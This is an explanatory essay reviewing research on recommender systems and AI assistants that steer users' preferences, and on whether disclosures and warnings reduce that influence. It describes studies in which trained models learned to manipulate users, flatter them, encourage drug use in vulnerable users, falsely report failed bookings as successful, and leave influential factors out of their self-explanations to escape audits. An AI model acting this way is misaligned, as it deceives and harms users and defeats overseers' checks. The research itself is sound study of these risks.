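Making the bookshop's system maximise only the next click would remove the incentive to change readers' tastes in the two-visit example, but recommendations could still change them by accident. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) analyses a mathematical model in which recommendations gradually alter preferences. In that model, recommending what people like most can pull each person's taste towards the closest item available. If our reader loved quiet novels about lighthouse keepers and the closest books in stock were naval adventures, the shop would keep showing her those until she preferred them.

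The training process can also bring the incentive back. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a system behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* when the system would learn to act on it. They built a simple game in which a system could give up half a point in one round to gain a full point in the next. They set the system to maximise only its current round's points, so it should never have given up the half point, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

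Then they added a second layer of training. They ran many copies of the system in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. When the groups were large, the systems often learned to give up points now for points later. Copies that happened to do this had higher scores at selection time, so they multiplied, although no single copy had a long-term goal.

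One common learning method failed the test even without the second layer. In three of five runs, it gave up the half point 80–90% of the time. The system usually repeated its previous action, so when it gave up the half point, it also tended to collect the full point from before, and it learned from that association.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented this in the simple game by rotating the copies between environments, so that one copy's sacrifice benefited another. The fix did not work well on a simulated news site, where readers became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Selection between copies made predictions accurate sooner on that site, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further.

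Something similar could happen in a company. Suppose the bookshop trains several ranking models, each to predict only the next click, and keeps whichever brings back the most readers after six months. The shop is then selecting for long-term effects, including changes in readers' tastes, even if an engineer inspecting any one model would find only next-click prediction.

### Two explanations for more clicks

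If a new ranking model gets more clicks, it may understand its users better, or it may be better at exploiting the limits of their attention and judgment. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark to separate these explanations. Before any recommendations, it shows each simulated user every item alone and records how likely she is to click. The items with the highest scores are her initial favourites. The researchers then train a recommender, let it interact with the users, and measure two things:

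click rate = clicks / items shown

favourite share = clicks on initial favourites / all clicks

If the click rate rises while the favourite share falls, Zhu and colleagues treat this as a sign of manipulation.

One of their examples uses a decoy. A traveller chooses between a fast, expensive option, which she slightly prefers, and a slow, cheap one. A third option, the decoy, is slower and more expensive than the cheap one, which makes the cheap one look good. Moving the cheap option and the decoy to the top of the list raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% but cut the favourite share from 49.9% to 24.2%. A company that watched only clicks would have seen a small improvement.

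The next results come from a longer simulation, in which each user received up to 20 recommendations from ten topics.

| Recommender | Click rate | Favourite share |
|---|---|---|
| Follows initial preferences | 36.33% | 66.92% |
| Learned, ignores recent clicks | 37.25% | 52.83% |
| Learned, uses recent clicks | 38.27% | 31.95% |
| Plans ahead | 38.60% | 28.01% |

The planning recommender got fewer clicks than the first one for nine rounds and more from the tenth, the same pattern as in the two-visit example. Unexpectedly, it did this by steering people towards topics with better material. Low-quality items used up a user's time faster in this simulation, so people stayed longer when they saw better ones. A recommender designed to help people might get the same scores, so the benchmark can show that a system led people away from what they first liked, as both the decoy and the planner did,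 but not whether it exploited them.

Zhu and colleagues ran two further tests with user models they fitted to real records, one from a search engine and one from a games company. In the search test, ordering results by initial preference gave a click rate of 19.6% and a favourite share of 83.8%, while the click-maximising order gave 23.2% and 55.0%. The results of the three learned methods were much closer to those of the initial-preference order, with click rates of 20.1–20.3% and favourite shares of 72–75%. The learned methods gained at most about a fifth of the extra clicks available, although half their training data came from the click-maximising order.

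Training data strongly affected the learned systems, which generally became more manipulative as more of the data came from a manipulative ranking. A model could therefore learn to manipulate from its predecessor's logs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can heavily manipulate real users, but this goes further than their evidence, since even their "real" users were models. The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), is a little more careful than the preprint. It says that a high click rate "does not necessarily mean" a better understanding of what users initially preferred, while the preprint left out "necessarily".

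### Assistants that learn whom to flatter

Developers can also train an assistant on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from users played by other language models.

In one setting, users told the assistant about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, they asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge, and they disapproved if the assistant mentioned an error. Before this training, the model had behaved well in nearly all the settings. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage the drug use, and to say that failed bookings had succeeded or to talk users out of travelling.

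Most people seeking help would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It could identify the susceptible users from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers found the same effect without such direct descriptions.

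A model can learn to target vulnerable people without any plan to find them. When training rewards whatever answer each kind of user approves of, the model scores best by learning to tell those users apart, which is also how harmless personalisation works. Developers more often train assistants on ratings from paid workers, and the model then usually has no information about who will judge its answer. But an assistant that remembers past conversations has a good deal of information about its user.

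Williams and colleagues had trouble detecting and preventing the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from making them, which is harder to spot.

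No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that one setting was unrealistic because its users enjoyed the harmful things the assistant talked them into. They found similar behaviour in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters, still small by 2026 standards. The 2% result probably matters most for real assistants, because it means the problem could arise even if nearly everyone gives sensible feedback.

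### The over-agreeable ChatGPT update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of such ratings. But it involved real users, and the result is what one would expect if people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

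OpenAI's checks also missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' response.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help if users came to regret the flattery. But it could also create the incentive in the two-visit example, because a system can increase users' later satisfaction by changing what satisfies them.

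Sycophancy can change how people handle conflicts. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained a model on those ratings would therefore reinforce the behaviour that made people less willing to make amends.

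### How much of this happens on real platforms?

Most of the evidence for learned steering comes from simulations that researchers designed so that steering users would increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a recommender optimising for long-term reward would steer users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated readers. Such experiments show that a learning system can find a way to increase its reward by changing people if one exists, but they can't show that one exists with real people.

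A deployed recommender may also be unable to find a way to steer people. It would have to detect that a recommendation today leads to more clicks weeks later, despite everything else that affects what a person reads. Even the deliberate changes to feeds in the browser trials described earlier moved people's feelings only slightly. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could detect an average effect that small, but learning which sequence of posts would produce it in a particular person is much harder. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

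This objection is weaker for assistants, because the simulated drug users gave a thumbs-up after a single flattering answer, so the model could learn to exploit them without planning ahead. It is also weaker for recommenders than it used to be. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that companies including YouTube and Meta had published work on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, with significant gains in real use. This work shows that large companies pursue long-term engagement, but not that their systems have learned to increase it by changing people's tastes.

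Few studies have looked for such changes on real platforms. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for readers to change their preferences, as one would expect if Amazon profited from predictable customers. Its measure of this difficulty, called Barrier-to-Exit, rose over time among the readers it analysed. But the study had only part of the data that Amazon's system uses, so changes in its catalogue or customers might also explain the rise.

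*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which draws on an experiment at Netflix, describes a different kind of influence, in which a recommendation changes what a viewer watches without necessarily changing what she likes. In its model, recommending a title gives it a bonus. The viewer will watch that title even if she would get more from another, as long as the difference is smaller than the bonus. The trial on X in the previous section did find changes in opinion, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm promoted conservative activists because changing people's opinions had been rewarded in the past.

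Outsiders can seldom find out whether a system has learned to steer people, and Carroll and colleagues add in their 2023 paper on defining manipulation that companies have little incentive to publicise a demonstration of it. Even published code may not show whether it happens. X's scoring formula appears to ignore long-term effects because it covers only reactions to a single post. But it could still favour posts that change X's users if the company chose the undisclosed weights by testing which ones kept people coming back for months.

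## Does telling people about the influence reduce it?

The most common remedy for hidden influence is disclosure. If the bookshop tells our reader that its assistant is promoting one publisher's books, she can discount its advice or look elsewhere. In experiments, the effect of disclosure has depended on what people were told. Telling them they were dealing with an AI did not measurably change how much it persuaded them. In several experiments, though not all, the AI's persuasive effect fell by at least half when people were told what it was trying to achieve.

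### The persuasion knowledge model

Most of these experiments draw on a theory that *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed for advertising. According to the theory, people learn what sellers want and which tactics they use, and they use this knowledge to decide how to respond when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. For example, a compliment from a shop assistant means something different to a customer who remembers that the assistant earns commission.

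*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on product placement, paid blog posts and similar material. On average, disclosure helped people recognise that something was an advertisement and understand that the advertiser wanted to change their minds. It also made them more resistant and lowered their opinion of the brand, but had no significant effect on what they intended to do, such as buy the product.

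Recognizing an ad alone helped people remember the brand without changing their opinion of it. Their opinion changed when they understood the advertiser's intent. So a label that only helps people recognize an ad could help the advertiser.

A label also has to be noticed and tell people something they don't already know. Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of disclosures was rather low. Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa (2017), in *This Post Is Sponsored*, compared Facebook posts by a celebrity and by a brand. The word "Sponsored" made people use their persuasion knowledge only when the post came from the celebrity, presumably because everyone knows a brand's own post is advertising. According to *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance*, such a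 label may not alert people by itself, but it creates more distrust if they have already read a warning about sponsored content.

### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies that few people hold firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They showed each of 1,601 Americans one argument. Some participants saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw a label attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

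On average, the arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect was probably below two points. Older people, though, responded somewhat less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations. In late July 2026, they asked each of 1,500 British adults for their views on one of 60 policies, then had them chat with a bot from "a campaign promoting this policy". They instructed the bot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing this goal.

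People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy. Others first saw a card, which they could not dismiss for ten seconds, saying that they were about to talk to an AI, and then a banner throughout the chat. They moved 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out the labels having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it added no new information. In every group, 98–99% of people knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who were shown no label falsely remembered seeing one.

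This can't explain the earlier result. Only 31% of the readers to whom Gallegos and colleagues showed no label thought an AI had written the argument, so most people who saw the label learned something from it. Of those who saw it, 94.6% believed it, but the label still made no difference. Perhaps this is because readers who know that a machine wrote an argument still don't know whether the argument is good or why someone wanted it written.

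Both experiments used text that relied on evidence, which people may find credible whoever wrote it. They also measured only persuasion, and labels can have other uses, such as helping people avoid AI-generated posts. But the results are a problem for any law that relies on such labels to protect people from persuasion. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI (covered in a later section).

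### Revealing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group the same card with three additions: a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and a quotation of the relevant part of its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. This group moved only 6.3 points.

The bot had no information about which card each person had seen, so it could not have adjusted its arguments to the card. The estimated effect of the disclosure was protective for all 60 policies. People who saw the disclosure argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also didn't rush through the chat, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

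Half the persuasion remained after the disclosure, but that doesn't necessarily mean the disclosure failed. People can know that a campaigner wants to persuade them and still learn from the evidence he offers. To find out whether the disclosure improved people's judgment, researchers would have to check whether it made them discount bad arguments more than good ones.

The card disclosed the bot's aim, its method and its instructions to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Disclosing the instructions to conceal may have been especially damning. Cain and Banker (2020) make a similar criticism of experiments with human advisers in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A real bookshop would probably write something milder, such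 as "Our assistant highlights books from our partners".

But a much vaguer warning has also worked. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning didn't say that the model they were about to talk to would do this. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%).

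In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the AI would argue. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, but the difference between the two was well within the margin of error.

The 48% figure depends on how the warning's effect is averaged. When Orchinik and Rand averaged it in points instead of percentages, which weights the topics differently, the effect was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. That is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. Some of that 8.4-point change also wasn't persuasion, because the AI usually argued against people's starting positions, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time anyway. The experiments are good evidence that the warning helped, but not of exactly how much.

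### Warnings about flattery and distortion

Other general warnings have done little. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw no banner above the chat, and others saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A stronger banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the most severe added that such validation has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

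The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

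The effects in the first three rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings change what people think of the AI without reliably reducing its influence.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. An effect of 0.08 is close to one of 0.11, and its confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 0.19. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, so they can't rule out a small but worthwhile benefit, though a large one is unlikely. Everyone in the experiment talked to a flattering chatbot, so there was no measure of how far the flattery had moved them.

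Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings had so little effect. People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them, and the influence may work through those feelings. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects themselves.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found a similar lack of response among people who write with AI. In their main study, 1,501 British writers wrote paragraphs about political issues and edited an AI's versions until these reflected their opinions. Other people who read both thought the writers seemed more confident, better educated and more extreme in the AI versions. Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

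The writers may not have known that this could happen, so the researchers recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them a pop-up notice, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a version. One notice warned that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Without a notice, people edited the AI's text 23.1% of the time and preferred it 57.8% of the time. The notices did not reliably change either rate.

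Röttger and colleagues think writers may knowingly accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. But although a writer can see that her paragraph is clearer, she can't see how extreme she will seem to strangers. A warning about what AI tends to do doesn't show her whether it has done so in this paragraph, or which sentence to change.

The researchers had more success by changing the system. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce distortion, but using software to pick the least distorting of several drafts did. Writers liked those drafts less, which suggests that some of what they value in AI prose is linked to what distorts their opinions.

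### Pointing out tactics as they occur

The largest reduction came from an interface that commented on the AI's messages during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone to make high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

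About half the participants had DISARM, which interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM put a small tag under each manipulative reply, labeling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When participants clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect the reader and described the hidden aim it could serve. It also kept a running count of the tactics in a summary.

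People without DISARM moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's position, while people with it moved 3.30, a difference of 12 points, or 78%. After adjusting for conversation topic, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.9 to 16.3 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about half the shift to all of it.

Before each reply, the chatbot had to write a plan with at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM displayed the contents of that plan, so it relied on information that a company will not supply if it wants to hide its influence.

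Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. A language model's agreement with them ranged from only 0.01 to 0.11, so the team abandoned the attempt. The 78% therefore estimates what perfect information could achieve, which users could not have today.

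*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that had to identify manipulation from the text. 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained scripted manipulation, such as flattery or a glowing description of the worse of two hotels. When a separate language model detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and displayed a question for the user to consider.

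The dog gave some false alarms. Nearly a third of its alerts were for messages that weren't scripted to be manipulative, and the researchers found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of such messages. The dog still reduced the influence of the manipulation. People without any protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% for people with the dog. Half of the unprotected group chose the hotel with the higher price and lower ratings, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

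Poonsiriwong and colleagues could detect manipulation from text more easily than Smith and colleagues, partly because they scripted five fairly obvious patterns and gave the detector matching definitions. Each group also had only 30 people. If the dog's bark makes people reject whatever the chatbot has just suggested, a mistaken bark may make them reject good suggestions too. A fair test would compare how often people follow honest suggestions with and without the dog.

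### Why do some disclosures work?

These experiments suggest several possible explanations, and the table sets three of them against the results.

| Disclosure | New to most people? | About this particular case? | When people saw it | Reduced influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this argument (Gallegos and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | With the argument | No |
| This chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No | Yes | Before and during the chat | No |
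| The chatbot's aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Yes | Before and during | By half |
| AI can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Unclear | No | Before | By a quarter to a half |
| The chatbot may flatter you (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Unclear | Partly | During | Not detectably |
| AI distorts your writing (Röttger and colleagues) | Unclear | No | Before editing and choosing | No |
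| Tactics and hidden aims (Smith and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | During | By 78% |

Giving people new information isn't enough by itself to reduce the influence, because the AI label on the policy arguments was new to most readers and had no effect. A warning doesn't seem to need to be specific, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as the one that revealed which side the AI would argue.

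It is harder to judge when to warn people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some people about manipulative patterns before the conversation instead of interrupting them during it. Those people followed about 60% of the manipulative suggestions, which was not significantly below the unprotected group's 71.7%. But it was also close to the 53.7% for people warned during the conversation, and the study was too small to show that either approach works better. The general warning shows that advance notice can work.

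The content of the disclosures fits the results better. The disclosures that worked told people that someone might be using the AI to change their minds, and according to Friestad and Wright, knowing this should produce resistance. The AI labels identified only a source, and the warnings about flattery and writing described a side effect that could occur without anyone intending it.

The effect of disclosure may also depend on what people can do with the information. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side can look for holes in its case, but if she asked it about a quarrel with her sister, learning that it flatters its users doesn't give her another account of the quarrel. People don't need advice on how to respond, though. Smith and colleagues gave none, and the people with DISARM carried on the conversation without any resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged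 the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Those who went along with the chatbot more tended to move further towards its position, but this may be because people who were easier to persuade argued less.

The book-shopping experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because warning shoppers about promotion and labelling the sponsored books didn't significantly reduce the assistant's influence. Shoppers may see promotion as normal in a shop. The labels also identified the favoured books without revealing that the assistant was talking down the others.

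People can sometimes resist manipulation without showing measurable signs that they noticed it. The barking dog reduced compliance, but people who had it flagged no more manipulative messages than anyone else and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Across all five groups, 80% of people flagged nothing. Flagging took effort and brought no reward, so people may have noticed more than they reported.

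Less encouragingly, some people may change only their answers and not their beliefs. Someone who has just read that a chatbot wants to change her opinion may not want to admit that it did. Eisend and colleagues describe a related process, in which people adjust their responses to limit the effect of persuasion they have recognised. Reluctance to admit influence might explain part of the reduction in reported beliefs. It is less of a worry for choices between hotels, or for Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, where the measure included a decision about which of two charities should receive $100.

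### Influence that works even when announced

Disclosure does little to reduce some kinds of influence. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatments someone would want if too ill to say. The form came with options already selected. These defaults influenced people's choices even when the researchers disclosed them, either before people filled in the form or afterwards with a chance to revise it. Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues found much the same in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), where a default contribution to climate protection still worked after people learned that it might influence them.

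Defaults probably still influence people after disclosure because keeping them saves effort and many people have no strong preference. Listeners who learned that the bookshop's audiobook app stops by itself at night might well keep that default, but this wouldn't prove that they approve of it, since people who don't bother to press play may not bother to change a setting either.

Open argument can be more effective than hidden steering. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people used an ordinary chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had kept the ordinary chatbot, a single openly persuasive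 conversation at the end moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

The hidden version had so little effect mainly because the subject rarely came up. But in most of the disclosure experiments, the researchers made sure everyone had a persuasive conversation. These experiments therefore show how much disclosure helps once such a conversation happens, and could greatly overstate how much political persuasion it would prevent in everyday use. Shopping is different because a customer who asks a shop's assistant for a book has already raised the subject.

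### What disclosure can cost

Disclosure can make people distrust good advice. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were more inclined to replace an adviser who disclosed a conflict of interest, even when they had all the information they needed to see that the advice was good. A bookshop that admits to a sponsorship could therefore lose customers to one that hides it. Similarly, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, so a campaign has good reason not to volunteer such information.

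The evidence is mixed on whether warnings and disclosures make people distrust AI more widely. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI in general, but they have not yet tested how it affects persuasion that helps people, such as a chatbot talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. In the DISARM experiment, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups after everyone had learned about the manipulation. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the disclosures.

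Disclosure can also make the advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias, and that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest exaggerate more. Some exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Others feel morally free to push harder because they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations in further experiments.

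Suppose a novel deserves 6 out of 10 and the bookshop's assistant rates it 8. A reader who trusts the rating is wrong by 2 points. The shop then starts disclosing its sponsorship, and she subtracts 1 point from the assistant's ratings. If the shop responds by having the assistant rate the novel 10, she concludes that it deserves a 9 and is now wrong by 3. Disclosure helps her only if she discounts the rating by more than the shop raises it in response.

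Even if a language model doesn't feel licensed by disclosure to influence users more, the people who write its instructions might. A company that had to reveal its assistant's aim could rewrite the instructions until sales recovered. None of the AI experiments here tested for this, because the researchers kept the chatbot's behaviour the same whether or not people saw a disclosure.

Competition might restrain hidden influence. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But an adviser's reputation suffers only if clients can tell they got bad advice, and the book shoppers were as satisfied with the persuasive assistant as with the neutral one.

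Warnings may also wear off. People saw these disclosures in a single session, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Smith and colleagues, expect that repetition could weaken the effect. Even the interviews that Smith and colleagues held with 12 people while designing DISARM showed signs of fatigue. An early version kept a detailed list of tactics beside the chat, but people found the list overwhelming and rarely used it, so the final version interrupts users only once.

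Finally, a warning can reassure people who should stop using a chatbot. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes a manipulative chatbot seem safe because something is watching it. In their experiment, DISARM considerably lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but had less effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so nobody could respond to the first warning by leaving the chat.

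## What could an interface show that would let users judge a recommendation?

Our reader can't judge whether to buy the harbour novel from a warning that an assistant may be manipulative. She would need to know something about this particular recommendation, such as why the bookshop made it, what she would see under other settings, or what similar readers do when they aren't shown it. Companies already show users some of this information, with mixed results.

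### Explanations of why an item appeared

A shop may explain why it recommended a novel with a line such as "Because you finished *The Lighthouse*." The line is true if the shop would not have recommended the novel had the reader not finished that book, but it could instead be a plausible story that makes her more likely to accept the suggestion. She can't tell which from the line itself, and a shop that keeps whichever explanations get the most clicks will end up with persuasive ones, whether or not they are true.

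In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements so that they could compare the real targeting criteria with Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations (*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*). In 79 experiments, they targeted people who had two or three particular attributes, but Facebook's explanation never gave more than one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, Facebook always gave the most common one. For an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it mentioned only video games.

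The rarer attribute usually reveals more about why an advertiser chose someone. Andreou and colleagues point out that an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding one that almost everybody meets, such as using a mobile device. In another 65 experiments, the researchers chose no location, yet Facebook gave the user's current location as a possible reason for the ad. They did not think Facebook was misleading people on purpose.

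Facebook's advertising has changed since then, and advertisers can now let Meta's software find an audience for them. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 ads from 201 Facebook users. Of the ads for local goods and services, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as that the user was an adult in the United States. If Meta's system picked the user, an explanation like this can list everything the advertiser chose and still omit the reason the user saw the ad. The researchers could not confirm which ads used that system.

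Other explanations have been false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran an automated TikTok account that never commented. For 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it, the explanation included "You commented on similar videos".

Users also have to find the explanation. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) catalogued 210 labels, explanations and controls in the mobile apps of six social platforms.

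| What the notice was about | Visible beside the item | Linked to a history, log or public archive | Offered a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (114) | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertisements (67) | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation (29) | 14% | 14% | 31% |

Notices in a settings page typically took four taps to reach. Guo and Wei did not test whether the explanations were accurate, and users would rarely be able to test them either, because there were so few links to a history or log.

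Language models can write more fluent explanations, but fluency doesn't help users tell whether an explanation is true. *FIRE* (2025) criticises systems that learn from customer reviews how to explain recommendations, because a review describes someone's experience of a film, not the software's reason for suggesting it. One such system produced the explanation "this is a great movie".

Tests of explanations can also miss why an item was recommended. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) compares explanations with the reasons people gave for their own choices. If our reader said she wanted a book about the sea, the shop's explanation might match her reason even if the shop recommended the book because the publisher paid. The paper also examines four cases where the researchers knew in advance which places had led to a recommendation, which is closer to what a suspicious user needs.

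Facebook users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) wanted short, non-technical explanations that included the aim of the content. A shop could meet that request with one line about who is paying for the recommendation.

### Asking an assistant for its reasons

Our reader can ask an assistant why it recommended the novel, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what influenced the recommendation. In the drug-advertisement experiment, most of the models' written answers didn't mention the advertisement.

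Researchers can check a model's account of why it gave an answer by changing one factor at a time and seeing whether the answer changes. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this method and describes how a model may leave out a factor that mattered or exaggerate one that didn't.

Checking every factor takes a lot of work, but if an auditor checks only those the model reports, the model can avoid scrutiny of a factor by leaving it out. Suppose the bookshop's assistant says it chose the novel for its setting, style and length. The auditor tests all three, finds that each made a difference, and never tests the sponsorship. The paper proposes spending a small part of the same budget on checking factors regardless of what the model reports. Results from five models on four benchmarks were consistent with this, although the models did not reliably work out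 the incentive unless the researchers made it explicit.

A user can roughly test what influences a recommendation by asking again with one detail changed, such as a lower budget. But she can't remove an operator's instruction to favour a publisher, which is the factor she would most like to test.

### Controls over what appears

Controls let a user change her feed and see what happens. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts. They trained an account to like cooking videos, then copied its viewing history to several new accounts. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked every one "Not Interested". That 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for an account TikTok had never personalised.

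Many TikTok users say the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues think the reduction can be real and still fall short of what people expect. Few people would press the button as consistently as the automated accounts did, and TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press.

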